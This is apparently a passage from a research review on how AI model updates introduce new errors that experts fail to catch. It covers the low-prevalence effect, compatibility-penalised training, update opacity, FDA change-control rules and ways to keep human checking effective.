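Some people did seem to mind easy failures. After seeing five failures on easy diagrams, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid about 9 cents less than those who followed the subject more closely. This comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, people who know that AI can fail at easy things may be less alarmed when it does. Many experts who use AI at work probably know this already.

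People's ratings of an AI can be more sensitive than their bids, and several studies of trust and reliance have likewise found that opinions changed more clearly than behavior. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated AI systems that had failed to detect people in images. For one class of misses, the average rating was 56 when the person was easy to detect and 73 when detection was moderately difficult. Similarly, Anthis and colleagues found in their survey that failures on easy diagrams reduced how useful people expected AI to be.

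Neither study shows whether people catch new errors. The diagram study tested ordinary adults with a single version of the tool, and they never had to decide whether to accept its work. The reported bids are averages over easy and hard diagrams, so they don't show whether people became wary of the particular kind of diagram the tool had failed on. After an update, that wariness would be more useful than a general loss of enthusiasm for the tool.

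### Rare errors

Even familiar kinds of error may become harder to catch when an update makes them rare. People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in 50% of searches, and 30% of the time when it was present in 1%. Later experiments found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage, and signs of disease in mammograms and pictures of skin.

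Professionals show the low-prevalence effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity probably doesn't explain all of these misses, because real tumours and concealed weapons can also be hard to see.

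The effect occurs in people who look every time, so it differs from complacency in the sense of skipping checks. They may get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation for some circumstances, but the explanation can't be complete. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the effect, and making people respond more slowly didn't help. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, led people to find more of the rare ones, and the bursts also caused more false alarms. People may instead require stronger evidence before they report a target they don't expect.

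If the effect applies to AI errors, it would reduce the benefit of an update but probably not cancel it. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, people would miss about 35 targets in 1,000 searches if half the searches contained one, and about three if 1% did. Targets became 50 times rarer, but the share people missed rose only about fourfold. An update that halves an AI's errors increases the number that go undetected only if the share the expert misses more than doubles. The effect alone is unlikely to be that strong, though it could add to the harm from errors that are also harder to see.

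Whether this applies to AI errors is less certain. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) comes close to testing it. It studied people who labelled data for AI systems that detect rare events. They too missed more targets when targets were rarer, and in one experiment they missed over half when only 10% of the items contained a target. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced the misses, but not in this case. If three people each independently miss a target 60% of the time, a majority vote will miss it about 65% of the time.

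These people judged the data themselves, though, not an AI's recommendations about it. The closest evidence on recommendations is the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, in which people with the more reliable program rejected a smaller share of its wrong plans. This result fits the low-prevalence effect, but it is weak evidence and could also mean that people checked less.

The effect probably applies most to checks that involve searching, such as reading a long AI-written report for mistakes or looking for a tumour that the software hasn't marked. It should matter less when the AI points to one spot or one fact and the expert only has to compare it with something else, and it doesn't affect automatic tests.

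An error that is both rare and of a new type could be especially hard to find. Wolfe and colleagues mixed common targets into the search to help people find more of the rare ones, but this was one of six methods that failed. An expert who regularly catches an AI's usual mistakes may therefore be no better prepared for an unusual one.

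## What developers and employers can do when they update a model

Before release, a developer can train the new version to keep the old version's right answers, which reduces the number of new errors. After release, developers and employers can influence what experts believe about the new version, how often they check it and how many errors they find when they do. Keeping the old version forever is rarely safe, because a model's performance can decline even if the model stays the same, as *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) points out. For example, a hospital may replace its record-keeping software, or wealthier people may move into the area, and the model then receives data unlike its training data.

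### Training that penalises new errors

Bansal and colleagues propose adding a penalty for new errors to the loss that training minimises:

*total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right*

The ordinary loss covers every training case, and the developer chooses the weight λ. Setting λ = 0 gives normal training. At λ = 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right adds twice as much to the total loss as an equally confident mistake on a case it got wrong, so correcting one old error no longer offsets introducing a new one.

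A developer can train the model with many different weights on the compatibility penalty and plot accuracy against the compatibility score. Bansal and colleagues did this with data on reoffending, credit default and deaths in hospital. The curves were fairly flat at first, so the new version could stay right on more of the cases the old version got right, with little loss of accuracy. At higher compatibility scores, each further gain in the score reduced accuracy more. Penalties that made the new version imitate the old one worked less well, because the old version was less accurate.

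The penalty applies equally to every case the old version got right, including cases that users always check. A developer may therefore give up accuracy to protect answers that users would have checked anyway. Weighting the penalty toward cases that users no longer check would avoid this, but the developer would have to know which cases those are.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to image classifiers in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. Their method tries to preserve the margin, which is roughly how far the model scores the right category above the closest alternative. If an update shrinks the margin, a slight shift in the boundary between two categories can turn even a confident right answer into a wrong one.

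For language models, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) describes training an add-on, called an adapter, that makes the new version more compatible with the old one. On classification tasks, the adapter cut new errors by 40% for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 and by 39% for Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5, which still left about 60% of them in place. Accuracy also rose by up to 7%, so improving compatibility doesn't always reduce accuracy. The adapter helped much less when the old version was far weaker than the new one. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it removed only 1% to 5% of new errors in classification. On maths problems, where Phi 1 had been right just 3.4% of the time, it removed 2% of new errors and made the new version less accurate. This failure matters little in practice, since any sensible expert would still have been checking a model that was nearly always wrong.

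A developer can also keep the old version running and choose between the two versions' answers case by case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists this among several methods. Sheng and Lu tried a simple form of it, in which they ranked requests by the risk of a new error and sent the riskiest 10% to the old version. They estimated the risk from signs such as the new version's confidence or the probability the old version assigned to the new version's answer.

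Only one of Sheng and Lu's three examples gave a clear net gain. When Gemma 2 replaced Gemma 1.1 on short programming tasks, the old version corrected 5 of 17 new errors. But it also got some tasks wrong that the new version had got right, so accuracy rose by only 1.8 percentage points, or about three tasks in 164. Sheng and Lu chose the warning sign after seeing the results, and a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

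They also suggest using such signs to call in a human reviewer, which looks like the better use when checking is quick. If a programmer had checked the riskiest 10% of the tasks herself, she could have caught the same five errors and still kept the new version's right answers. A random 10% would have contained fewer than two of those errors. The flags would let her check more of the tasks that are likely to be wrong without adding to her total work.

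### When the more accurate version is better

A developer may have to choose between a highly compatible update and a more accurate one. Suppose, for illustration, that the compatible version makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, all of a familiar kind. The more accurate version makes 40, of which 20 are familiar and 20 are new. The expert catches 81% of familiar mistakes, as she did with the old model in the first worked example.

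| Share of the new errors that she catches | Errors that get through, compatible version | Errors that get through, more accurate version |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| 62% | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 30% | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| None | 11.4 | 23.8 |

The more accurate version is better for her if:

*new errors × share she misses < familiar errors removed × share she would have missed*

Here the update removes 40 more familiar errors than the compatible version does, and she would have missed 19% of those, or 7.6. If she misses no more than 7.6 of the 20 new errors, she will miss no more errors overall than with the compatible version.

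An expert who checks every recommendation, and whose check works equally well on new errors, should prefer the more accurate version because it leaves her fewer mistakes to correct, unless the new ones are much harder to fix. The doctor in the readmission example should usually prefer the compatible version, because she can't check a forecast and no longer examines those for elderly patients. If both kinds of user receive the same update, no single value of λ suits them all.

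### Update opacity

Developers can also tell users what has changed. Hatherley argues that this is harder than it sounds because updating creates "update opacity," meaning that experts can't tell by inspecting a system why its current and previous versions give different outputs for the same case.

Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its answer. After an update, she enters the same details for a very similar patient and gets a different diagnosis. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and she can't find out why it changed. She could face the same problem if she worked at two hospitals that each retrained their copy of the system on local patients. Hatherley expects this "update opacity" to slow users down as they relearn when to trust a system. He also fears that some will defer to the new version because they are tired or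 assume that newer means better.

One objection is that human experts also change their minds, and clinical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that unexplained changes cause trouble in these cases too, as when recommendations on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic and left many doctors confused and distrustful. But a doctor can ask a colleague why her advice has changed, and one colleague affects far fewer decisions than a widely used model.

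He considers seven remedies and finds none of them fully satisfactory.

| Remedy | What it offers | Main limits, according to Hatherley |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of single answers | A rough account of why the current version gave this answer | They leave out the previous version |
| Model cards (short descriptions of a model and its test results) | General information about performance and limits | Too broad for a particular case, and developers often neglect to revise them |
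| Testing the new version | Evidence that it performs better overall | A better model doesn't guarantee better decisions |
| Explanations that compare versions | A rough account of why the two versions answered differently | They may be wrong but convincing, and they give users more to read |
| Update cards | A list of changes in performance, training data and known weaknesses | Impractical if updates are very frequent, and silent on the model's reasoning |
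| Compatible updates | Fewer new errors | They can cost accuracy, and some conditions, such as sepsis, have no agreed test for the right answer |
| Interpretable models | A model simple enough for users to follow | They may be less accurate, though researchers dispute this |

Hatherley concludes that interpretable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until something better exists. His argument is philosophical, and his evidence that updates disrupt users comes from the 2019 game with crowd workers.

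He may be too critical of update cards. To decide which recommendations to check, an expert needs to know where the new version goes wrong, but not why. A card stating that the model is now wrong about one elderly patient in ten would be enough to protect the doctor in the readmission example. A more serious problem is that the developer has to discover these errors first, and may never have tested the group of cases that a particular user has stopped checking.

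### Showing users where two versions differ

*Assessing Policy Updates* tested whether a well-chosen comparison helps people judge an update. The 280 participants, recruited online, tried to improve a simulated agent that moved around a grid. The agent earned points for collecting blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and every step it took. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with. The software then offered to replace it with whichever ready-made agent best matched their corrections. Participants knew the replacement might be worse.

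One group read only that the agent had changed, and had to accept the replacement. The other three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. The first of these watched them on the grid that participants had just corrected, the second on a random grid, and the third on the grid where the two agents' scores differed most.

The choice of grid mattered most when the update did harm. When the new agent was worse across a standard set of 18 grids, people who saw the grid with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the grid they had corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, so they accepted more than half of the harmful updates. They were better at judging that one grid, though, where they recognised 89.8% of improvements, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the grid with the largest difference.

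These two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen (4.98 and 4.90 on average), so a developer who relied on users' opinions of the two displays would not have learned that one of them hid most of the harmful updates.

The participants weren't experts, and they had corrected the agent themselves, so they had a personal reason to expect it to improve. The software could also calculate both agents' scores on every grid, whereas in professional work, finding the most informative cases requires past cases with known answers.

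A hospital has many such cases because it knows which of its past patients returned. Suppose the old version was wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, and the new one corrects all 50 but makes 20 new errors, all on elderly patients. The versions then disagree about 70 patients. If the doctor looks at 20 of the 1,000 patients at random, she will probably see no new errors. If she looks at 20 of those 70 instead, she can expect to see about six, all on elderly patients. The review might take her an hour or two, and it would show her which kind of patient the new version gets wrong, which she couldn't learn from overall accuracy. Some users of the Civil War photograph website made this kind of comparison themselves when they could switch between models.

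### Rules on updates to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get permission for updates in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it recommends that manufacturers describe the changes they intend to make, how they will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they expect. These plans are optional, according to *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on the previous edition of the guidance. If a manufacturer follows an authorised plan and the new version meets the plan's performance criteria, the FDA doesn't review the device again.

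Doctors may therefore receive a version that the regulator has never examined, so what manufacturers tell them matters. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the FDA may require labelling that says a device contains machine learning and has an authorised plan. As updates arrive, the labelling should summarise each change, the evidence for it, and the inputs and outputs it affects. It should explain how users will hear about changes, for example through release notes. The news site Healthcare Dive reports that manufacturers should also specify whether they will install changes automatically and whether every site will get the same ones. This information would help Hatherley's doctor who works at two hospitals.

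A good description of the affected outputs would serve much the same purpose as an update card. But unless the plan sets criteria for a particular group of patients, a new version can make new errors in that group and still meet its performance criteria. The update in the readmission example would pass any test of overall accuracy.

A notice that says only that the model has changed probably does little. In the photograph experiment, people who believed the model had changed made about as many comparisons as people who didn't. Notices are easy to send, but an expert who receives one for every small change may stop reading them.

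FDA is still deciding how to treat generative AI in medical devices. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that asked for views on several topics, including how to monitor these devices once they are in use. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. Taylor (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. These efforts cover only medical devices, so they don't protect programmers whose coding assistants change suddenly.

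### Keeping experts checking

Employers can train experts with examples of the AI's failures, which should change where they expect it to go wrong and make them check more. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, such training worked only for the kind of failure that people had experienced, so examples of the old version's mistakes may do little to prepare experts for the new version's. Cases that only the new version gets wrong are better examples, and a developer who has compared the two versions already has them.

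Developers can use the same cases to test whether the experts' usual check still works. Before release, a developer could mix 20 new errors with some right answers and ask a few experts to check them as they normally would. If the experts catch 18 of the errors, users need little further protection, but if they catch only 5, users need a different check, such as an extra automatic test. This suggestion is based on the arithmetic of catch rates, not on an experiment.

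An employer can also insert known errors into everyday work and record whether experts catch them. This measures how many errors get through, and it may keep experts alert by making errors less rare. The evidence for the effect on alertness comes from Wolfe and colleagues' work on visual search. Bursts of frequent targets helped but also led to more false alarms, and mixing in common targets of another kind didn't help. The inserted errors should therefore probably resemble the ones the new version makes.

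Inserted errors can also lead experts to check more than is sensible. In the earlier example, a two-minute check that could save an hour was worthwhile only if more than 3.7% of recommendations were wrong. Suppose an update has cut the error rate to 2%, and the employer adds 20 known errors to every 1,000 recommendations. Now 3.9% of the recommendations the expert receives are wrong. If missing an inserted error is as bad for her as missing a real one, she has good reason to check everything, even though the checks take 34 hours and save only 18. An employer could still justify this where real errors harm patients or customers, but not where they only waste the expert's own time.

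Twenty inserted errors also give only a rough measurement. If an expert misses 8 of them, her long-run miss rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. For a more precise estimate, the employer would need to combine results from several experts or wait months. The employer would also need a reliable way to remove every inserted error before anyone acted on it.

Developers and employers can ask experts for their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer, to stop that answer from influencing what they notice. Biswas cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on "cognitive forcing", or designing software so that people have to think before they accept advice. The paper's title says that such designs can reduce over-reliance on AI. How much time experts lose by going first depends on the task. A pathologist who estimates the share of tumour cells at a glance loses only seconds.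 A programmer who had to write the code herself before seeing the AI's version would lose the whole benefit of having an assistant, even if she could check its code quickly. Experts who go first can also still defer to the AI afterwards, as some of the radiology residents did when they revised their grading of a mammogram.

### Making checks visible to colleagues

Experts also see how their colleagues use an AI. If everyone else accepts its answers unchecked, a newcomer may conclude that checking is unnecessary. In Biswas's simulation, 400 users choose over 100 rounds whether to work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked or check it. Each user mostly chooses the option that seems most valuable, and accepting unchecked answers becomes more attractive as more of the user's contacts do it.

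Biswas tested three remedies on hard tasks with a poor AI. "Regret" in the table is the average value users lose by not choosing the best available option, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1.

| Situation | Share who check | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Users see others accept answers unchecked | 4% | 0.22 |
| The same, but checking costs a quarter as much | 12% | 0.24 |
| The same, but the social pull is 40% weaker | 17% | 0.20 |
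| The same, but users also see others check | 100% | 0.07 |

In this simulation, making checks visible helped far more than making them easier. But no real users took part, and the result depends heavily on how strongly Biswas assumed contacts influence a user. Accepting answers unchecked gains 0.3 in value if all of a user's contacts do so, while checking gains 1.0 if they all check visibly, as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. When the effect of visible checking was weaker, checking recovered only partly.

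The figures also slightly understate the benefit of making checks easier. Regret compares users with the best option open to them, and easier checks improve that option, so regret can rise even if nobody does worse than before. In a separate analysis of the same difficult setting, the effort required to check influenced over-reliance more than any other factor Biswas varied. The simulated AI never changes, so the simulation can't show whether visible checking would continue after an update that made errors rarer.

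A team could try the idea with little effort, for example by showing beside each AI-written report who compared its figures with the source. The display should include something that requires a real check, such as the line of the accounts that the reviewer used. A tick box would be easier to add but would require only a click, which is all that most of the testers who approved a dangerous command in Claude Code had been asked for.
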